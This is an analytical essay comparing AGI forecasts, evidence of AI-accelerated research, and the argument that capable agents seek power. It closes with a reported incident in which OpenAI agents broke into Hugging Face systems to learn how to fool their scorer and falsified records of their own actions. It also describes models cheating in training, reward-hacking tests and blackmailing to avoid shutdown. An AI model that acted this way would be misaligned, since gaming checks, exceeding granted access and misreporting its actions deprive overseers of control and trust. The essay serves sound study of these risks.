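In November 2025, Sutskever guessed that a machine able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Three months later, Amodei gave roughly even odds that what he calls powerful AI would arrive within one to three years. In August 2026, Ng said AGI was still decades off. Each man was talking about a different machine, so part of their disagreement is only about words. The rest is largely about whether AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up.

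### What each of them is forecasting

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a powerful AI that would be smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It could use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

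To test whether a system meets his definition of minimal AGI, Legg says he would give it a large set of tasks that people can typically do. If it passed, he would have a team spend some months looking for an ordinary task that it failed. If the team found none, he would accept the system as AGI. He reserves the term full AGI for a system that also matches what exceptional people can do.

Hassabis asks for that higher standard from the start, and he counts invention as part of it. One test he has proposed is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

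Ng's definition is even stricter in one respect, because it covers any intellectual task a person can do. 网易's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview he gave in August, lists two of his examples: original research lasting several years, and learning to drive through dense rainforest after a few minutes of practice. Ng added that anyone who lowers the bar far enough can say AGI arrived thirty years ago.

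Sutskever would judge a system by how fast it learns. He told Patel that its deployment would include a period of trial and error in each job, like the one a new employee needs. The system he forecasts could therefore fail Ng's test on its first day at work.

Applying Legg's and Ng's definitions to the same model shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried it and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Under Ng's definition, GPT-6.2 Astra isn't AGI, because people at Epoch do this work and the model can't do it well enough.

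Under Legg's definition, the same result counts for very little, because most people couldn't do Epoch's work either. Only a failure at something most people can do would count, and such failures are getting harder to find. The best candidate is memory. A new office worker who is corrected on Monday still remembers the correction on Friday, whereas a model needs additional software to keep notes. If those notes count as memory, it is reasonable to call GPT-6.2 Astra minimal AGI already. Legg might disagree, since he lists continual learning among the weak points of current systems.

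### The forecasts

| Who | When | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 50 per cent by 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Powerful AI: better than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, in millions of copies | About 50 per cent within one to three years, 90 per cent within ten |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI with all the cognitive capabilities people have | 50 per cent by 2030 |
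| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as a person | About a decade |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A machine that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years |
| Ng | August 2026 | AI that does any intellectual task a person can | Decades |
| Li | No clear forecast | No definition of her own; in 2024 she said she did not know what AGI meant | None |

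Different definitions explain some of these gaps well. Legg and Hassabis ran the same laboratory for years, and their dates differ by two years, about what one would expect given Hassabis's stricter definition. Sutskever's range is 2030 to 2045, so he could end up agreeing with either Hassabis or Ng.

Amodei expects within a few years a kind of AI that Ng thinks is decades away. Different definitions don't explain this gap, because a machine that met Amodei's description could carry out several years of original research, which is one of Ng's examples of what AI cannot do.

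Ng thinks people have a large "context advantage" over AI. Someone who has spent years with customers has noticed which prices make them wince and which promises they don't believe. Nobody wrote this down, and Ng sees no way for an AI system to get it in the foreseeable future. Amodei told Patel in February that his one fundamental doubt, even over long periods, concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Both see the same weakness in AI, but unlike Ng, Amodei expects skill at checkable tasks to carry over to the rest, as it already has to some extent.

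### Karpathy's decade and the "curve going vertical"

Karpathy based his forecast partly on his five years at Tesla. Self-driving cars were impressive in demonstrations decades before anyone could rely on them. He told Patel that getting from 90 per cent reliability to 99 per cent takes about as much work as getting from 99 to 99.9, and that software agents would have to go through the same slow process. He also doubted that AI would bring a sudden break from past rates of economic growth. In his view, programmers have been automating their own work since the first compilers, and AI continues that.

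Two months later, Karpathy changed how he worked. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he wrote about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November 2025, and by December agents wrote about 80 per cent of it. He still warned that they made the subtle conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer. In early 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", according to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*. In March he posted "this is what post-agi feels like" about a job that had run without his touching anything. He was commenting on one afternoon's work, not announcing that AGI had arrived.

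Karpathy moved to Anthropic in May to speed up pretraining research with Claude. About seven months after doubting agents, he was using them to build better ones. Axios noted that laboratories were already competing to automate parts of AI development.

Karpathy's post of October 2026 tried to explain why people disagree so much about what AI can do. Business Today reported that he sorted the world's population by the AI systems they use. By his count, about six billion people have barely touched a language model, one or two billion use free chatbots now and then, and about 20 million use the strongest public models for professional work in fields such as programming and mathematics. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* reports his estimate that the smallest group, about 5,000 people, can use unreleased systems inside the laboratories. He wrote that most professionals see modest benefits,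 while a small fraction "are experiencing the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

Karpathy does not withdraw his ten-year forecast in either account of the post. He explained that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer and where companies can make a lot of money, which makes programming and mathematics special cases. AI can improve very rapidly in those fields while AI that does every economically valuable task remains years away. But he made the forecast two months before what he considers the turning point for agents, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

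### A simple model of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do further research. Whether progress then accelerates explosively or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. We can state this condition exactly with a small model.

Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and let *A* be the speed at which AI systems do research. Suppose that

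*A* = *E*ʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much the speed rises with total effort. If *r* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41 per cent, because the easy improvements are gone. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort nearly triples the speed.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Each doubling of *E* requires twice as much new work as the doubling before it, but the systems work 2ʳ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long as the last.

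With *r* = 1.5, that factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real process can do that, so something outside the model would have to slow it down. With *r* = 0.5, the factor is 1.41, and the doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. AI still does all the research and still improves, but its research speed rises by the same amount each year. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long. Nobody has measured *r* for AI research well enough to know whether it is above or below 1.

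The model's largest omission is limited compute. Researchers have to test their ideas on expensive chips, and an AI system that thinks ten times as fast does not get ten times as many chips. One way to include this is to suppose that research speeds up only in proportion to *A*ˢ, where *s* is 1 if a shortage of chips never slows research and lower if it does. Each doubling then takes 2¹⁻ʳˢ times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so the doublings get slower. The same optimistic assumption about ideas would lead to an explosion if compute were plentiful.

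Companies also buy more chips every year, which speeds up progress whether or not AI does any research. The model leaves that out too, along with the weeks a large training run takes, the decisions people still make, and any pause for safety.

### Would a million copies of Sutskever help?

Some forecasters imagine a laboratory running a million copies of a brilliant researcher. Patel asked Sutskever about this scenario, with Sutskever as the researcher being copied. Sutskever said he didn't know how much the copies would add, but that returns would certainly diminish because a laboratory wants people who think differently.

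In the model, duplicated thinking lowers *s* just as scarce chips do. Suppose the output of *n* copies grows only as the square root of *n*. A million copies would then do as much as a thousand independent researchers of the same quality. That is an enormous loss, but a thousand researchers as good as Sutskever would still make a formidable laboratory. His objection therefore gives good reason to expect less from copying than the number of copies suggests, but much less reason to think copying would achieve little.

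He also described ways around it. He thinks models resemble one another because developers pretrain them on the same data, and that reinforcement learning has started to make them differ. If developers had agents compete on a problem, an agent that saw the others all trying one approach would have a reason to try another.

On compute, Sutskever's historical examples support the other side. He pointed out that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition used two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used more than 64. Large computers help to build the best product, but he thinks researchers can often prove an idea with much less. If he is right, a shortage of chips would slow the search for ideas less than in the model with *s* = 0.5. On his account, the speed-up depends mostly on whether AI systems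 can have the ideas at all.

Amodei thinks AI has already begun to speed up its own development and that the effect is gradually growing. In February 2026 he told Patel that programming models made Anthropic's overall progress perhaps 15 to 20 per cent faster, compared with about 5 per cent six months earlier. By September he was writing that recursive self-improvement was beginning across the industry. Hassabis was more reserved in January, when he said at Davos that it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without people involved. Faster research would bring Amodei's predicted dates closer even if people stayed in charge of it.

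### Time horizons and real work

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two hours.

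METR's January 2026 table gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. METR considered measurements beyond that length unreliable because its test set contained too few long tasks. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold each year. If that pace continued from 16 hours, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in mid-2028.

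The doubling time used to be longer, at about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the simple model, it would shrink if *r* were above 1 and AI did the research. But it began shrinking around 2024, when AI did very little research, so the likelier causes are reinforcement learning and heavier spending.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving on checkable work but did much worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction takes the same sort of judgement,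 and researchers don't learn for months whether they chose well, so these results support Sutskever and Ng against the fastest forecasts. Amodei had also expressed doubt about this kind of task.

Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart would lead people to expect, and that the gap is growing.

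OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Its November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By October, the shares were 46 and 35 per cent. Fitting a METR-style curve to those four numbers gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

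Naam is clearly right that the horizon is shorter, since two hours is a small fraction of METR's 16 or more. But it grew from 50 minutes to two hours in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's rate. His claim that the gap is widening rests on a stricter standard, 80 per cent success, at which the horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four numbers can't support precise estimates so far from the data. Still, Karpathy's years with self-driving cars would lead one to expect agents to improve quickly at succeeding half the time and slowly at succeeding reliably.

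### Automated research at OpenAI

OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, its *Research acceleration* report (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal, and gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

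By October, a typical OpenAI researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents monitored training runs without help 79 per cent of the time, but succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the overall improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

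Uneven automation limits the total gain. If agents did half of all research work ten times as fast and the other half stayed the same, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.8. Even if they did their half instantly, the factor would be 2. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main constraint. Deciding what to work on seems to be one of these tasks, since high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents produced. Ng has noticed something similar in ordinary software companies, where writing code has become so fast that the slow part is choosing what to build.

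There are early signs that agents also contribute to the choosing. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every central idea in their work. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the ability that Sutskever's argument depends on.

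OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported median answers of 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and these researchers did not actually have to give anything up. Still, the answers suggest that they find chips harder to spare than colleagues, as one would expect if compute is a serious constraint.

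The most important figure is how fast the models improve, and it has changed little. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the best models from all developers since late 2024. Agent use rose many times over while OpenAI's models made these gains, but most of that increase came in the last few months, so its effects may not have reached the models yet.

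### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Its report of 5 November, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

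METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, AI alone made Anthropic's progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. Eight months earlier, Amodei had estimated a speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

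Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR calculated 1.9 from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR explained that its number was higher than the one for Haiku because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 isn't evidence that research sped up in between.

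The twofold figure has other weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the ones AI does best. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to appear to be pulling ahead, although a company seeking light regulation would not want to appear to be losing control of the pace.

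METR was right to give very little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A person who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom works independently, so for now people are still involved in each cycle of Anthropic using AI to build better AI.

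Even so, this is the best evidence so far for Amodei's claim that the loop has begun, and fairly strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research at one leading company. It doesn't show that the speed-up will reinforce itself. In the simple model, if *r* is well below 1, a laboratory can double its pace and then take much longer to double it again. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

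We would therefore learn more from a second look at Anthropic in late 2027 than from the first. If its models were improving at four times the old rate without a matching increase in compute, Sutskever's doubts about copies would look mistaken and Ng's "decades" would be very hard to defend. If the rate were still about double, AI would have become an excellent research assistant, and the dates in the table would depend mostly on how long people take to find the ideas it can't find.

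## Do capable systems become agents with goals of their own?

Faster research would bring very capable AI sooner, but that alone wouldn't threaten people's control of it. A system could do a century of research in a week and still do only what people asked. The argument for serious risk depends heavily on its third premise, that systems this capable will act on goals of their own. Ng calls such fears science fiction, while Amodei says his company has already seen early forms of the problem in its tests. The question is difficult partly because people use "agent" and "goal" to mean very different things, some of them harmless.

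### Tools, agents and unintended goals

Four descriptions of an AI system often run together in this debate.

- A tool answers a request and stops.
- An agent pursues a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools.
- A system with unintended goals works reliably towards some result that its makers did not choose.
- A power-seeking system acquires resources, access or influence that its developers and users have not allowed, or resists their attempts to correct it or switch it off.

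A thermostat has a goal only in a minimal sense, and for practical purposes it is a tool. It keeps a room at 20 degrees, but all it can do is switch the heating on or off. Anyone can change its target by turning the dial, and it can't resist, because nothing in it represents the dial or the person turning it.

A chess engine plans many moves ahead, protects its pieces, takes space from its opponent and beats the best human players. It is an agent within the game, and even a power-seeking one. But it is harmless outside the game because its calculations cover only positions on the board. It may give up a queen to avoid checkmate, but it can't stop its owner from closing the laptop. To be dangerous, a system that skillfully and relentlessly pursues a goal must also represent a world that contains people and off switches, and have some way of acting on that world.

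A chatbot that answers a question about tax law is a tool, even though its model has learned a lot about people and off switches. Developers can turn the same model into an agent by connecting it to a browser or a command line and running it in a loop, so that the result of each action helps determine the next. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes it, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

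It is harder to establish whether a coding agent also has unintended goals. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug, and it deletes the failing test instead. A single case could be a blunder, or a reasonable reading of a badly worded request. But suppose it does something similar in hundreds of programs, even after users explain that they want working code, and finds a new workaround whenever they block the last one. Whether or not it "really" wants anything, it would then be behaving as though its goal were to make the tests pass, and that goal would predict its behaviour better than the developers' intentions would.

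People also disagree about how independent a system must be to count as an agent. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that an agent should be like an employee or intern one might hire. By that standard, he thought, agents did not yet work. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents one day before he heard the interview. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) explained that he was describing the same products as Karpathy but had a more modest definition: a model that is good at running tools in a loop. Such agents, he wrote, already existed for programming. Willison's standard is more useful for thinking about control, because an agent too unreliable to hire can still do damage if it runs tools in a loop for days.

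Legg defines a system's ability separately from its autonomy. In 2007, he and the theorist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition makes every intelligent system an agent of some kind, but leaves open where its goals come from. In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper, Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind rated a system's abilities on one scale and its autonomy on another, from tool to agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but in their view people still decide how much to grant.

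### The argument from capability to danger

The online reference article *Instrumental Convergence* traces the central idea of the argument to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, in 2008, and says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it further. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, gave a much fuller version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He put less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, or on a single developer coming to dominate the world. In outline, the argument runs:

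1. Developers will build capable agents, because agents are useful.
2. Training can give those agents goals that nobody intended.
3. Very many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down.
4. A capable agent will recognise this and act on it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer, questioned the first premise in 2019. In his model, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, separate systems do different tasks, such as designing circuits or checking contracts. Together they could do everything a general agent could, so nobody would need to build one. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the subject, grants that advanced AI need not consist of agents, but notes that there may be pressures towards building them. The obvious one is commercial, since a customer who can hand over a whole project gets more out of the product than one who has to approve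 every step.

By the autumn of 2026, little of this dispute remained. A typical OpenAI researcher's agents were doing several working days' worth of tasks each day, and 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Drexler's picture still fits in one respect, since most agents get a single bounded task and stop when they finish it. But in the incidents of July 2026, this did not keep agents within bounds, as Drexler might have hoped it would.

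### Where unintended goals might come from

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes the tests. An agent that aims to write working programs will earn nearly the same score as one that aims to pass tests, so training does little to favour one over the other. The two agents behave differently only when their aims call for different actions, for instance when they can alter the tests.

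In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) thinks that training a model is more like growing something than building it, and that a great deal can go wrong in the process. He rejects the view that models trained to do what people ask have no source of other impulses. On that view, a model is no more of a worry than a robot vacuum cleaner, which nobody expects to turn on its owner. Developers have already seen models flatter users, deceive them, cheat in training and, in tests, resort to blackmail, though nobody intended any of this.

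Amodei's most instructive example is an experiment at Anthropic. The company trained Claude in environments where it could cheat, and told it not to. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks it had concluded that it must be a bad person. The developers solved the problem by changing the instructions to say that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the environments. The wording of the instructions seems to have changed what Claude learned from the same act, which a developer who thought only about rewards would not have predicted.

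Critics say that such experiments are artificial, because researchers place a model in a situation that strongly encourages bad behaviour and then treat that behaviour as surprising. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody notices until later, and that the cheating experiment used environments from Anthropic's real training. This answers the charge of artificiality well, but it does less to show that training produces stable goals. A model that behaves badly after cheating has picked up a harmful disposition, which may or may not be a coherent, lasting aim. Amodei expects some fraction of such behaviours to be coherent and persistent, especially as developers train models for longer tasks. That is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

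### Why many goals favour staying switched on

The third premise is called instrumental convergence. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at poker have different final goals, but money, computing power and not being switched off would help both. These are instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve other goals.

A simple calculation shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose an agent can either allow its shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. Suppose also that its goal is just a ranking of the ten outcomes, and that every ranking is equally likely. Each outcome then has a one in ten chance of ranking first, so the agent does best by staying on under nine goals in ten. If a running agent could choose among 99 outcomes, the figure would be 99 in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general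 results of this kind in 2021. Roughly, they showed that if you take any goal and swap which outcomes it ranks highly in every possible way, most of the resulting goals are best served by the choice that keeps more outcomes within reach.

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such theorems. Some weaknesses are visible even in the toy version. Training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers reward models for stopping when a user tells them to, so the goals that training produces may come disproportionately from the one in ten. The calculation also counts goals without measuring how strong a reason each one gives an agent to seek power. An agent booking a flight has a reason to keep running until it finishes, but hardly any reason to take over an airline.

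These objections seriously weaken the claim that nearly any goal leads to a struggle for control, but they do much less to weaken the more modest claim that agents with difficult, open-ended goals will often find extra access useful. Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technological progress, made a similar distinction in an essay against the extreme version of the argument. He dismissed the reply that AI is "just software" as too weak, but still concluded that a trained professional, and perhaps a prudent layman, could use the AI of the time safely.

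### When breaking the rules pays

Even if a goal gives an agent some reason to gain power, it may have better reasons not to. Let *V* be how well the agent expects to do, by the standard of its own goal, if it keeps to the rules. Let *W* be how well it does if it breaks them successfully, *L* how well it does if it breaks them and fails, and *p* its chance of success. Breaking the rules is the better bet only if

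*p* > (*V* − *L*) ÷ (*W* − *L*)

Suppose full success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If an agent expects a value *V* of 0.9 from honest work, it should break the rules only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding that way (its probability of success, *p*, is above 0.9). If the task is impossible to do honestly, *V* is 0 and any chance of success is worth taking. A more capable agent will usually have a higher *p*, but it will also have a higher *V*, because it can do more tasks honestly. So greater ability doesn't automatically make rule-breaking more attractive, but an overambitious task does.

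Agents can recognise that a shutdown would stop them from achieving something. In an Anthropic test that Amodei describes, Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employee who controlled the switch. Models from other leading developers often did the same. An agent that consistently followed the argument for avoiding shutdown would blackmail the employee whenever the odds were good enough, rather than only sometimes.

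Amodei objects to the fourth premise mainly because it assumes an agent with one narrow goal, which it pursues by whatever means work best. But Anthropic's researchers have found that pretraining on human writing gives a model a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", and that later training mostly selects among them. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, not only what to achieve. In the formula, an agent that values following rules for its own sake has a higher *V*, perhaps so high that no chance of success, however large, would tempt it.

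Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, rejected this description of his side's argument. In a reply that a reader quotes in a discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the paperclip maximiser had a single goal only to keep the example simple, and that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous. He is right that adding more goals of the same type changes little, since paperclips and staples both take steel. But his reply doesn't address the point about means, because a system that also wanted not to deceive people would pursue its other goals differently. How reassuring Amodei's objection is therefore depends on how firmly models hold such commitments when a task is going badly.

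### Amodei's middle position

Amodei rejects both the view that AI systems can't turn against people and the view that they inevitably will. He doesn't think misalignment is even probable from first principles. He thinks the pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about them are wrong.

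A more moderate argument worries him. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and those that are both will become more dangerous as models become more capable. The argument doesn't depend on predicting which behaviour will cause harm. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how people treat animals. It might seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry character, without calculating that power would be useful.

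The objections to instrumental convergence don't defeat this position, because it doesn't depend on the claim that most goals give a system reason to seek power. But it is vague as a result. "Some fraction" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, and Amodei doesn't say which. The position also requires that a strange behaviour survive testing, persist, and occur in a system able to overcome everyone who tries to stop it.

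Amodei argues that well-behaved AI systems may not keep the others in check the way people do with one another. People vary enormously, whereas AI systems share training methods across the industry and may all descend from a few base models. A flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them. If one person in a thousand is violent, the other 999 can usually cope, but a company running a million copies of the one violent model in a thousand would have no peaceful majority in its data centre. He adds that even a small number of misaligned systems could do great harm wherever a technology makes attack easier than defence.

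### What the others have said

Ng made his best-known remark on the subject in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars could in principle become overcrowded, but people would have to settle there first. Ng was arguing that the problem was too distant for useful work, and he didn't deny any of the four premises. His argument was sensible in 2015, when no AI system could carry out a varied task over many steps.

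Ng's more recent "science fiction" remark is a stronger claim, since it suggests that the danger is unreal, not just distant. He hardly denies the first premise, because his company DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build agents. Given his estimate of one in 10 million, he most likely considers two other steps nearly impossible, that agents will form dangerous goals and that people will fail to stop them. He could reject either one and still accept that agents sometimes break rules.

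Sutskever expects agents to become less predictable the more they reason. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he gave the example of chess programs, whose moves surprise the best human players. But even when people can't predict a strong program's next move, they can predict that it will try to win and will probably succeed. Unpredictable reasoning makes an agent harder to supervise step by step, but it doesn't show that the agent's goal will differ from the one its developers intended.

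In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever came closer to the disputed premises when he said that people might dislike what a sufficiently powerful system did if it single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal. He suggested that perhaps developers shouldn't build a reinforcement learning agent in the usual sense, and noted that people tire of one reward and move on to another. He and Amodei therefore see much the same danger in the relentless pursuit of one thing, but Amodei thinks today's models are already less single-minded than the systems in the classic argument.

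Karpathy described a different way of losing control in his 2025 interview with Patel. He thought that as people put autonomous systems everywhere, they would most likely gradually stop understanding them and then lose control of them. He imagined many competing systems, some going rogue and others fighting them off. When Patel pressed him, he said that many of these systems might still be tools acting for particular people. Society could lose control of the outcome even if each system did roughly what its owner wanted. If Karpathy is right, unintended goals make loss of control worse but aren't necessary for it. He also said the scenario was the kind of thing he would put in a science fiction novel, so it is a guess rather than a worked-out forecast.

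Hassabis said on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that he worried about people misusing AI and about whether developers can keep control of AI as it becomes more autonomous and powerful. He treats the question of control as open, which puts him nearer to Amodei than to Ng, but he hasn't said which of the four premises he accepts.

Li has said less than any of the others on this question. In *From Words to Worlds*, she set aside both utopian and apocalyptic stories and stressed that people develop, use and govern AI. This is hard to dispute as a claim about who is responsible, but it leaves open whether a system could come to pursue goals its developers never chose. She doesn't appear to have taken a clear position on that.

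### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. Each task required an agent to attack a practice program through a specific weakness and submit a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

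Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

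Within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, so they did not need to steal them. They held back because they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the answer in the wrong way. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues.

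The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
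| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These numbers are rough, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

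The agents clearly met Willison's definition of an agent. They also sought power in the limited sense of gaining access that nobody had granted them. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials closely fit instrumental convergence, because both are useful for many tasks. Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, though the false entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

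Other parts of the story fit the classic argument badly. An agent that cared only about its own task should protect its chance of finishing it. Several agents instead accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. One that still had a large budget hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on. The incident also did not test whether the agents would resist being switched off. Most of the leading ones stopped at the same moment, probably because something external ended their runs without warning. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some noted that they had lost access and waited.

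### The UK tests

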